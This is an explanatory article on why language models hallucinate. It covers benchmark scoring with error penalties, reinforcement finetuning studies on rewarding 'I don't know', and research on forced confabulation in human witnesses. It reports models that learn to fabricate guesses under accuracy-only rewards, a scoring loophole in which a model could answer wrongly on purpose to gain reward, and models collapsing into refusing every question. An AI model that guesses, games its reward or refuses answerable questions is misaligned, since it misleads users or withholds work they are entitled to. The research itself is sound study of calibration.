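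The table gives version 1.1 results for four models. Artificial Analysis publishes the net scores of the first three, the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.1, and the hallucination rates of the two Gemini models. The other figures are approximate because they come from the company's October announcement of Gemini 4 Carbon or from arithmetic on the published figures. The last column shows scores for the same answers with a penalty of 3.

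| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score (penalty of 1) | Rescored with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score with a penalty of 1 per error, because Fable got 20 more questions right per hundred but also made 20 more errors. A researcher who looks up every answer would prefer Fable, but a pharmacist with no time to check would prefer Argon, and a penalty of 3 reflects the pharmacist's preference. Argon ranks last of the four models on plain accuracy but second, close behind Carbon, with the higher penalty. This rescoring may be unfair to the Claude models, which might have abstained more if the prompt had stated the higher penalty.

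The hallucination rate can mislead when reported alone. A model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%, and a model with less knowledge than Fable could have a lower rate and still make more errors.

Not all newer models are more cautious. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting, compared with 50% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate on the test than GPT-6.2 Astra, which still guesses at more than half of what it does not know.

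On the older version 1.0 questions, the penalty for wrong answers cancelled out Claude Fable 5.1's gain in accuracy over Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the newer model got 67.2% of the questions right, compared with 65.4% for the older one, but that its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6% against 63.6%. These figures work out at about 23.8 wrong answers per hundred questions for the newer model and 22.0 for the older one. The newer model gained 1.8 right answers and 1.8 wrong ones per hundred, so the net scores were level, although it would have ranked higher on accuracy alone.

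### When nobody states the stakes

Kalai and colleagues concede that conventional tests are closer to real use in one respect, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Someone who asks for an elevator's capacity, for example, does not mention a nine-point penalty for errors. An open rubric measures whether a model can follow a stated threshold, which is a different skill from working out from an ordinary request how much a mistake would matter.

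Their results suggest that stating the penalty makes a large difference. With the same penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the prompt stated the rule and 0.05 when it did not, so the first score would overstate how well the model does by default. They suggest that a test with unstated penalties, chosen to suit each question, could measure how well a model judges the stakes, but someone would first have to quantify the harm from each kind of error. They cite the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, which ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one without specifying by how much.

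This objection shows a limit on what open rubrics can measure, but it does not justify going back to plain accuracy, which implicitly sets the threshold at zero. Hardly any user would choose that threshold for a question of fact. A fixed, unstated penalty is arbitrary too, but it at least tests whether a model holds back without a reminder. Unstated penalties and open rubrics therefore measure different things, and a developer could reasonably want both.

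### Answers that are partly right

Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained works well for a question about a date. It works less well when a model replies "I would guess 30 September", because the examiner has to score the reply as a plain answer or an abstention when it is neither. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is deliberately simple and that tests should eventually handle hedged answers. Artificial Analysis makes a small allowance by counting partial answers separately from wrong ones.

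A 500-word biography is harder to score, because a single mark for the whole text gives a model no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail. One solution is to score each atomic claim separately, with 1 point for a true claim, −L for a false one and 0 for an omitted one. The same algebra then applies to each claim, so a model should include a detail only if its chance of being true exceeds L/(1 + L).

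When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 500 words instead of 100, about 10.5% of the claims it added were false by the earlier estimate, so an average added claim had about an 89.5% chance of being true. That is well above the 75% threshold for a penalty of 3 and just below the 90% threshold for a penalty of 9. Whether the longer biography is worth requesting therefore depends on how harmful an error is, which a scoring rule can take into account, unlike factual precision.

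Scoring each claim separately can also distort answers. A true but irrelevant claim would earn a full point, so the rule would reward padding unless the examiner gave irrelevant claims a zero. With a penalty of 9, a model would also lose 9 points instead of gaining 1 whenever the checker rejected a true claim, and automatic checkers are less reliable when they reject a claim than when they accept one. Training on this score could lead a model to leave out true but obscure details that a reader could not easily find elsewhere.

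### Whether scores shape the models

The argument for changing the scores depends on developers building models to do well on them. Kalai and colleagues maintain that developers do this. The claim is plausible, and three of the four work or have worked at OpenAI, but they present no direct evidence for it. Their experiment shows which method would score higher but doesn't test whether a developer would adopt it.

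Accuracy-based tests evidently do not force developers to build models that guess at everything. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most of the factual questions, when most leaderboards gave no credit for abstaining. Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which almost never guesses.

Developers also want low hallucination rates because customers ask about them. OpenAI advertised one when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first gave the rate as 4.2%, then as 2% later the same day, and that the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance. GPT-6 Astra's rate on AA-Omniscience is 50%, so the advertised rate and the benchmark rate clearly measure different things. A company that chooses its own test can advertise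 a low rate even if its model doesn't abstain when it should.

Kalai and colleagues expect separate hallucination tests to achieve little as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing, so they would rather change those benchmarks. Artificial Analysis has partly done this. Its Intelligence Index, a widely cited overall ranking of models, now gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15%, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating. If the second part is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the model that guesses in the 100-question example would score lower on this part of the index than the one that abstains, with 6.8 of the 15 points compared to 11.

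But the effect on the overall ranking is small. By the same calculation, AA-Omniscience as a whole gains Gemini 4 Argon a little over one point relative to Claude Fable 5.1. When Artificial Analysis introduced the current version of the index, Argon was eight points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Coding makes up a quarter of the index, so a developer who wants a higher rank has more to gain from improving coding than from teaching a model to abstain.

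The increase from GPT-6 Astra's 50% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% fits this account, because the newer model also scored five points higher on the index. But it fits equally well with OpenAI ignoring the index and the extra guessing being a side effect of some other change in training. Scores of finished models can't show which explanation is right, because any two models differ in much more than the incentives their developers faced.

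## Training a model to abstain without making it useless

Researchers can isolate the effect of an abstention penalty by training two copies of the same model, changing only the reward for answering "I don't know."

### How a reward for right answers eliminates "I don't know"

With GRPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement finetuning, the model answers each question several times, and a program scores the answers and calculates an advantage for each:

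advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

Suppose a model answers the same question eight times. One answer is right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, the average reward is 0.125. The right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each, so the update makes "I don't know" less likely along with the wrong answers. If none of the eight is right, every reward is 0 and the update changes nothing. This reward can therefore make "I don't know" less likely but never more likely. Because the same parameters produce the answers to all questions, the model can also become less likely to say "I don't know" to questions it has almost no chance of guessing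 right.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions. Abstentions fell to zero early in training, while accuracy kept rising.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, ran the comparison of two copies. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. In both copies a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, but abstaining earned −1 in one copy and 0 in the other. These are the average results on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt:

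| Model | Documents | Right, abstaining earns −1 | Wrong, abstaining earns −1 | Right, abstaining earns 0 | Wrong, abstaining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen | No | 28.6% | 70.6% | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen | Yes | 47.9% | 50.1% | 37.6% | 14.6% |

Penalising abstention added between three and eight wrong answers for each extra right one. Since only the reward differed, this is direct evidence that an abstention penalty in training causes fabrication. However, the penalised copy was not always worse than the original model. When given documents, Llama answered 54.1% of the questions wrongly before this training and 47.7% after training with the penalty, because it got many more right.

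### Training on questions that have no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the loss of refusals in mathematics. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They used PPO, which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. The incentive was still the same, because a right answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and a refusal both earned 0.

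After training, the models refused far fewer unanswerable questions, in some cases over 80% fewer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems, for example, fell from 30% to 8%. The models' average refusal rates were already low before training, between 0 and about 20%. Every training question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but refusals still fell because that reply never earned a point.

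As a remedy, the team replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned a point. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by editing solvable problems, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making it vague. One original problem describes consecutive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard. Someone erases one, the rest average 35 7/17, and the model has to find the erased number. With "starting with 1" deleted, the problem has no unique solution. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers, did the algebra correctly and answered 37. A model whose training included unanswerable problems noted that the problem gave neither the first number nor how many there were, and answered "I don't know".

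Each cell below shows the result of ordinary training, followed by the result with 10% unanswerable problems.

| Model | Unanswerable mathematics refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | Accuracy on AMC 2023 (competition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
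| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The competition test has only 40 problems, so its larger losses are less certain than those on GSM8K. The smallest model barely improved in mathematics, but when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable, it learned to refuse about 90% of unanswerable questions on average, with little change in its accuracy on solvable problems. When 50% were unanswerable, most of the models lost more accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 45%, compared with 55% without unanswerable problems, and Llama averaged about 25%, compared with 36%.

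Some of the lost accuracy may come from faulty training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems that o3-mini had edited and found that about 13% were not proper unanswerable problems. If some of those still had a solution, the reward penalized the model for finding it.

The model scored 99% on the factual test even though the training contained only mathematics, but Shi and colleagues' results cannot rule out that it had started refusing nearly every factual question. A model that did so would also score 99%, because the factual test consists of questions such as "where are all aliens located?", and all the tests of answerable questions were mathematical.

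The remedy also leaves some of the original incentive to guess. An obscure person's birthday has an answer, even if the model never learned it. On such a question, a wrong answer and "I don't know" would still both earn 0, so guessing could still only raise the model's score. Mixing in unanswerable questions helps train a model to detect missing information, but it does not directly reward abstaining when the answer exists and the model never learned it.

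### Separate rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors

Wei and colleagues trained their second copy with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. In the earlier group of eight, this makes the average reward −0.5, so the right answer has an advantage of +2.12, each "I don't know" has +0.71 and each wrong answer has −0.71. If five of the eight were right and one wrong, the average would be +0.5 and "I don't know" would have a negative advantage. Abstaining therefore becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones and less likely when the reverse is true, which matches the 50% confidence threshold for a penalty of 1.

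Changing the middle value should make a model more or less cautious. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried four values with two smaller models. They used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and added an "I don't know" option.

| Model | Reward for abstaining | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
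| Llama 3.1 8B | Before training | 7.7% | 48.8% | 43.5% |
| | −0.5 | 15.4% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| | 0 | 24.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| | 0.5 | 33.7% | 50.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Before training | 7.3% | 65.4% | 27.3% |
| | −0.5 | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% |
| | −0.25 | 6.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| | 0 | 16.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% |
| | 0.3 | 41.0% | 48.0% | 10.3% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | Before training | 6.6% | 44.8% | 48.6% |
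| | −0.5 | 0% | 49.1% | 50.8% |
| | −0.25 | 7.0% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| | 0 | 78.0% | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| | 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For Llama, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 per hundred questions and right answers by about one. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 and right answers by 6.1. The second increase is worthwhile only for someone whom a wrong answer harms considerably more than a right answer helps.

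Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. Their results for Qwen offer limited support for this. All four trained versions got fewer questions right than the untrained model, and only the highest reward clearly reduced errors, by 17 points, but it also reduced right answers by 17 points. One small change in the reward raised Granite's abstentions from 7% to 78%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, and the overall trend is more reliable than any single result.

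On open-ended mathematics, the same reward did not teach Granite to abstain. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, and an algorithm cannot reinforce a response that never appears among the samples. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement finetuning, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong, while the original model got 46% right and 54% wrong. With reinforcement finetuning but not the preliminary step, Granite got 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with that result, teaching Granite to abstain avoided eight errors per hundred problems but lost 31 right answers.

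Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested 11 leading models of the time on mathematics, medicine and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the prompt announced a penalty of up to 100 points for an error. The researchers then turned to training, where they kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty for errors.

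They then trained Qwen3.5-4B and tested it on 2,538 hard mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. With no penalty, 88.6% of its answers were right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut the wrong answers to 6.25% and the right ones only to 87.6%, so the model avoided about five errors for each right answer it lost. A penalty of 10 cut the wrong answers to 2.75%, but the right ones fell to about 63%. When the penalty rose from 1 to 10, the model lost about seven right answers for each further error it avoided.

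Asking again can recover some of the answers lost to abstention. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 1 answered 77.5% correctly, and 92.5% when the researchers repeated the question after each abstention. But repeating a question until the model answers is a mild form of answer-forcing, so anyone who does this should also count the additional errors.

### When a model learns to refuse everything

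Granite's 100% abstention is an extreme case of what Gao and colleagues call the abstention trap. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions. In these groups, "I don't know" has a positive advantage, so it becomes more common before the model has had much chance to find right answers. Once every sample is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and learning stops. Gao and colleagues' model reached this point quickly with the smallest of three batch sizes.

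Developers usually add an anchor to the training, a term that penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. One might expect the anchor to prevent the collapse. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that under certain conditions it does not. Let a be the probability that the model answers, and v the internal score that determines a. For a single question, training pushes v by

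a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here m is the expected score from answering, v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the strength of the anchor. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward and the anchor. When the model answers half the time, this factor is 0.25. When it answers once in 10,000 attempts, the factor is about 0.0001, so the reward and the anchor are both about 2,500 times weaker.

If each question had its own v, the model would still learn to answer the questions worth answering. The collapse happens only if questions share parameters, so that hard questions lower v for easy ones too, and if answering everything would lose points on average.

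Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions chosen to meet the second condition. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 on 500 easy questions kept out of training. When the researchers forced it to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000. The models came from one family, and each had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so the collapse may not be as fast in ordinary training.

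The second condition roughly fits the other studies. Before training, Wei and colleagues' Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG with documents, and after training it abstained 24% of the time. Gao and colleagues' Llama started with 39% right and 55% wrong, and it fell into the trap when trained with the same reward. Granite started slightly below break-even and ended up abstaining 78% of the time, whereas Qwen3 started well above break-even and ended up abstaining 16% of the time. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by starting with questions that the model mostly gets right.

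Raising the penalty may not have the intended effect either. If a group contains one wrong answer and seven abstentions, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 to get a 90% confidence threshold may end up with a 50% threshold once the model rarely answers. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that omits this division, which may be one reason their penalties produced such distinct results.

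Che and colleagues propose that the model should answer every question during training and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The report earns

1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.7 earns 0.91 if the answer is right and 0.51 if it is wrong, and an honest report gives the highest expected score. On its own, this rule has a perverse effect. A model with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.79 for honestly reporting 0.3, but it could earn a full point by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0. The training therefore needs an additional reward of more than 1 point for a right answer. Abstention enters only when someone uses the model and a program withholds answers whose confidence is too low. In the small model, this training raised accuracy from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence exceeded the threshold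 rose from 47% to about 80%.

### Errors avoided and right answers lost

Gao and colleagues tested several remedies on the same Llama model. Their own method, KARL, adjusts the reward for abstaining on each question. If at least one of the model's sampled answers is right, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer; otherwise it earns a full point. To keep the model from abstaining too often, only right answers earn a reward on half of the questions in the first stage of training. They also tested R-Tuning, an older method that relabels questions the model cannot answer reliably with "I don't know" and trains it to copy the labels.

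All the training used general factual questions, so the last two columns show how well the results transfer. Each cell gives the percentage of right answers, then of wrong ones.

| Training | General facts | Biomedicine | Multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 18.0 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 82.4 / 17.6 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 | 27.9 / 6.5 | 10.3 / 1.9 |
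| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 10.9 |

R-Tuning transfers badly to new kinds of questions. After R-Tuning, the model refused 88% of the science questions, although the original model had answered 82% of them correctly. Wei and colleagues found a similar problem in school mathematics, where R-Tuning on factual questions reduced correct answers from 83.0% to 2.4%. Their own three-valued reward, also trained on factual questions, slightly raised correct answers in mathematics, to 84.6%, and reduced wrong ones from 16.3% to 12.7%.

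KARL keeps more right answers than the fixed three-valued reward in every column. Gao and colleagues stress that on general facts it even beats the untrained model by four points. But the same model reached 56.3% when training rewarded only right answers. Compared with that result, learning to abstain lowered accuracy by 13.6 points and prevented 27 errors per hundred questions.

Which method is better depends on how harmful errors are. On general facts, KARL scores 26.0 and the fixed reward 23.4 when each error loses one point, but KARL scores −7.4 and the fixed reward 0.4 when each error loses three. KARL penalizes abstention whenever a single sampled answer happens to be right, so it encourages some guesses that a cautious user would not want.

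Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, question whether a model needs to learn abstention. They reward only right answers in training, then use a separate program to estimate the confidence of each answer and withhold the least certain ones. To compare this fairly with models that abstain by themselves, they adjust the confidence cutoff until both answer the same share of questions. Across three open models and three sets of factual questions, their method's error rate among the answers given was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of Wei and colleagues' method, and 8.1 points lower than that of R-Tuning.

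The advantage over Wei and colleagues' method is slight, with a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also filtered an untrained model's answers by semantic entropy, and 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. The untrained model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which Wei and colleagues' model abstained. Training had therefore made the model better at answering, but no better than the filter at deciding when to abstain.

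A filter also lets one model serve both a researcher who checks every answer and a pharmacist who can't, because the cutoff can be changed after training. But the most accurate filter in the study uses the model's internal state, so a user of a commercial chatbot cannot add it. Withholding an answer also doesn't tell the user what is wrong with the question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to explain the problem by also rewarding it for identifying the missing information when it refuses.

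Most of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama 3.3 70B, whose wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% on average while its right answers stayed at about 51%. The drop in percentage points was smaller than for the 8-billion-parameter model, which made many more errors before training.

### Long answers and the preferences of raters

Each question in these experiments has one short answer, which a program can mark as right, wrong or an abstention. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards work poorly for long answers. A biography with nine true claims and one false one would get a single mark, and the update would make all ten claims more likely or all ten less likely. Rewarding each claim separately would avoid this but could favour saying very little, as in the one-sentence biographies that Amatya and colleagues found.

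Developers often score long answers by human preference. Raters choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. If raters like long answers and do not check the details, this reward favours additional claims whether or not they are true. Answers could then contain more false claims even if each claim remained as reliable as before. If raters prefer confident wording, the reward would also favour an exact date over "I don't know", even when the answers are the same length.

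Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, suggests that raters' preference for thorough answers makes large models too wordy, and cites earlier findings that reward models favour length. Hakim tested the effect of wordiness but not its cause. Hakim selected 115 problems, from a benchmark set of 1,485, on which small models had beaten large ones, and asked for brief answers, such as under 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points.

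The 26-point gain applies only to those 115 problems. They were chosen because large models had failed them and small models had solved them, so any new prompt would probably improve the large models' results somewhat and worsen the small models'. This selection inflates the gain, though it probably does not explain all of it. On reading comprehension, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models. The problems have short answers that are right or wrong, so the experiment shows that long reasoning can lead a model to a wrong answer, but it does not show that a preference for length makes a model invent facts.

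As a baseline, Wei and colleagues included a version of each model trained on human preferences. Without documents, Llama's wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 57.8% and its right answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7%. With documents, its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 49.6% and its right answers rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. Qwen's wrong answers changed by about one percentage point in either setting. Training on preferences evidently does not consistently increase fabrication in short factual answers. Because the answers were short, the comparison does not test the effect of a preference for length.

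## What forced answers did to witnesses' memory

A false answer can have effects long after someone gives it. Since the late 1990s, psychologists have studied this by showing people a film, making them answer questions about things that were not in it, and testing days or weeks later whether they remember their invented answers as part of the film.

### The forced-confabulation procedure

Ackil and Zaragoza ran the first study of this kind in 1998. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, a statistical summary of the field, describe its steps, which later experiments have largely kept:

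1. Participants watch a film. In 1998 it was a nine-minute excerpt from *Looking for Miracles*, with a birthday celebration, a boat trip and an altercation.
2. An interviewer asks about the film. Some of the questions are unanswerable because they concern things that clearly did not happen in it.
3. One group has to answer every question and guess when in doubt. A control group hears the same questions but answers only when certain.
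4. After a delay, usually a week, everyone takes a test of source memory, which is memory of where a piece of information came from.

In a later experiment, participants watched a film of a carjacking. A typical unanswerable question was what logo the criminal had on his shirt, which had no logo. In face-to-face versions, the interviewer tells participants beforehand that they must answer every question. Participants tend to resist the unanswerable ones, and the interviewer keeps asking for their best guess until they give in, so they know at the time that they are making the answer up.

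In forced confabulation, the question implies only that there was a logo, and the witness has to invent what it looked like. In the better-known misinformation experiments, the experimenter supplies the false detail, for example by asking about a yield sign after participants have seen a car stop at a stop sign.

The control group is necessary because people misremember films anyway. A week later, some would say they saw a logo even if nobody had made them describe one, perhaps because such shirts often have logos. Many experiments instead compare, within each participant, the details that person had to invent with false details that first appear in the final test.

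Witnesses should find an invented detail familiar because they talked about it in the interview, so the final test asks both whether they said it and whether they saw it in the film. A witness who answers "I said it, but I didn't see it" has an accurate memory. One who reports seeing it but not saying it has mistaken the interview for the film. One who answers yes to both remembers the interview but still believes the detail was in the film. Asking only "Do you remember this?" would not distinguish between these three witnesses.

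### Children and adults

Ackil and Zaragoza tested children aged 6 to 7, children aged 8 to 10, and college students. All three groups came to remember some of their inventions as real, but the effect was considerably smaller in the students. Riesthuis and colleagues add that, judging by the published graph, the effect was strongest in the youngest children.

A later experiment, *The development of differential mnemonic effects of false denials and forced confabulations* (2015), compared participants who were forced to answer with participants who could choose not to. It found the effect in children aged 6 to 8, but not in those aged 10 to 12 or in adults. Other studies have repeatedly found it in adults, so being older doesn't reliably protect a witness. When Riesthuis and colleagues pooled the available results, children and adults did not differ significantly. But they had only three studies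 of children and could not get the necessary figures from the 1998 experiment, so the pooled result is weak evidence against an age difference.

### When the interviewer confirms an invented answer

Zaragoza and four colleagues tested the effect of an interviewer's reactions to witnesses' answers in two experiments with adults, reported in *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001). The interviewer forced participants to invent answers about a film, then confirmed some of them with a phrase such as "Yes, ___ is the correct answer". After the others, the interviewer said only "O.K." and repeated the answer.

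A week later, participants had false memories of events they had knowingly made up. These false memories were more common and held more confidently when the interviewer had confirmed the invention. Participants were also more likely to bring up the confirmed inventions unprompted one to two months later.

This design isolates the effect of feedback well. Each participant received both kinds of reaction, in both cases after a forced answer to an unanswerable question, so the difference is hard to attribute to suggestible participants or suggestive questions. The design does not show how much of the remaining effect comes from having to answer, because every invented answer in the comparison was forced.

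Hanba and Zaragoza followed up in 2007 with repeated interviews. According to Riesthuis and colleagues, witnesses whose inventions had been confirmed repeated the same details more often, produced them faster and expressed less doubt. This is troubling because an investigator may well take a quick, confident and consistent answer as a sign of a good memory. Four published studies have tested confirmation, but only one reported enough detail for Riesthuis and colleagues to calculate an effect size, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

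### Inventing a whole event

Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) tested whether people forced to invent an entire event, not just a small detail such as a logo, would come to believe in it. In one scene of the film they showed participants, a camp counsellor stands up to make an announcement, loses her balance and falls, knocking food off a table. The interviewer falsely told participants that a prank had caused the fall, then made them describe the prank, name the person responsible and explain how it was done.

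Participants vehemently resisted giving the forced answers, and on a recognition test a week later, few accepted their own stories as real. Before this test, the researchers warned some participants that the interview had included questions about things that never happened. Among those warned, the forced group did not differ significantly from the control group, and nearly all of the effect at one week came from participants who were not warned.

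After eight weeks, participants who described the film in their own words included their invented events nearly 50% of the time. Some had correctly and publicly rejected the same events at one week. Participants had been warned that some of the interview was false, but this time the warning did not remove the effect. That makes it harder to argue that they were just repeating what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear.

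The two tests differed in more than their delay. At one week, participants judged whether particular events had occurred, whereas at eight weeks they told the story freely. The first test also reminded them of their inventions, which could have made the inventions more familiar later. But in 2013, Chrobak and Zaragoza found similar false memories after six weeks with both kinds of test. So the change of test does not seem to explain the result, and a long delay probably does matter for whole events.

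There is little evidence on the effect of delay for smaller details. Across all the experiments they pooled, Riesthuis and colleagues found no difference between delays of less than a week and delays of a week or more. Only one study used a delay longer than seven days, so the comparison could not have detected a change that takes two months.

### Why an invention can come to seem like a memory

The usual explanation is the source monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson and colleagues set out in 1993. According to this framework, people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, rather than from a reliable label stored with it. Memories of real events tend to contain sights, sounds, feelings and surroundings, while memories of imagined events contain more of the thinking that produced them, such as the effort of working something out.

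To describe a logo that does not exist, a witness usually has to picture a shirt, so the invention acquires visual detail. The witness may also remember hesitating, protesting and finally settling on something plausible, which helps to identify the logo as invented. If that memory fades faster than the picture, the witness is left with an image and no memory of having invented it. This would explain how people could reject a prank at one week and report it at eight. It would also explain why whole events take longer than details to become false memories, because they require more invention and leave witnesses with more memories of the effort.

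However, the account does not predict whether effort will make a false memory more or less likely overall. Effort can add detail, which makes a false memory more likely, but it can also leave evidence that the answer was invented, which makes one less likely. A test would need to measure separately how vividly participants pictured an answer and how hard they found it to produce.

Chrobak and Zaragoza proposed in 2013 that people are also more likely to adopt an invention if it explains something they did see. In the film, for example, a counsellor fell over, and a prank would explain why. *Mechanisms of eyewitness suggestibility*, which tests the idea in three further experiments, recounts their finding that false memories were especially likely when the invention helped to explain an outcome in the film. If they are right, asking "Why did she fall?" is riskier than asking about the colour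 of her shoes, because a made-up reason for the fall would explain something the witness saw.

*External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023) describes two other theories of false memory. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store the exact details of an event separately from its general meaning, and that the details fade sooner. After two months, a witness might remember little more than "someone got into trouble at a summer camp", which is consistent with a prank. Associative-activation theory holds that remembering one thing activates related ideas, some of which the person never experienced. Both theories could explain why plausible inventions survive. But neither depends on the witness having been forced to speak, so neither alone would explain why an invented answer should persist better than a plausible detail that someone else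 suggested.

Otgaar and colleagues also distinguish between believing that an event occurred and remembering it. For example, people believe they were born but don't remember it. A witness who reports a prank after eight weeks might picture it vividly or might have concluded that it must have happened. A free report does not show which, although either would mislead a court.

### Whether memory changed or only the willingness to say yes

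A person can give more false answers on a memory test without having a worse memory, simply by becoming readier to say yes. Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures sensitivity, which is how well someone distinguishes true items from false ones, and the response criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. In its simplest form, sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

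where H is the share of true items the person accepts, F is the share of false items accepted, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A witness who accepts 80% of true items and 20% of false ones has a d′ of about 1.7. So does a witness who accepts 90% and 34%. The second makes many more false identifications, but only because of a looser criterion.

In 2007, Kathy Pezdek and colleagues used the carjacking film to compare people who had to answer with people who could choose "don't know". A follow-up experiment in 2012 applied signal detection theory to the same comparison, with 102 student volunteers. The volunteers watched the five-minute film, then answered 14 questions about things it showed and six about things it did not. A week later, each took an 80-item yes/no test tailored to their earlier answers. For example, participants who had said that the criminal's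 shoes were brown answered separate questions about whether they were brown, black, white or red. Participants also rated their confidence, which let the researchers use a version of d′ that makes fewer assumptions.

A week later, the participants who had been forced to guess had a looser criterion, by roughly 0.8 to 1.3 standard deviations depending on the type of question. Their sensitivity was also lower, by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. The researchers concluded that forced guessing changes memory itself as well as the readiness to say yes.

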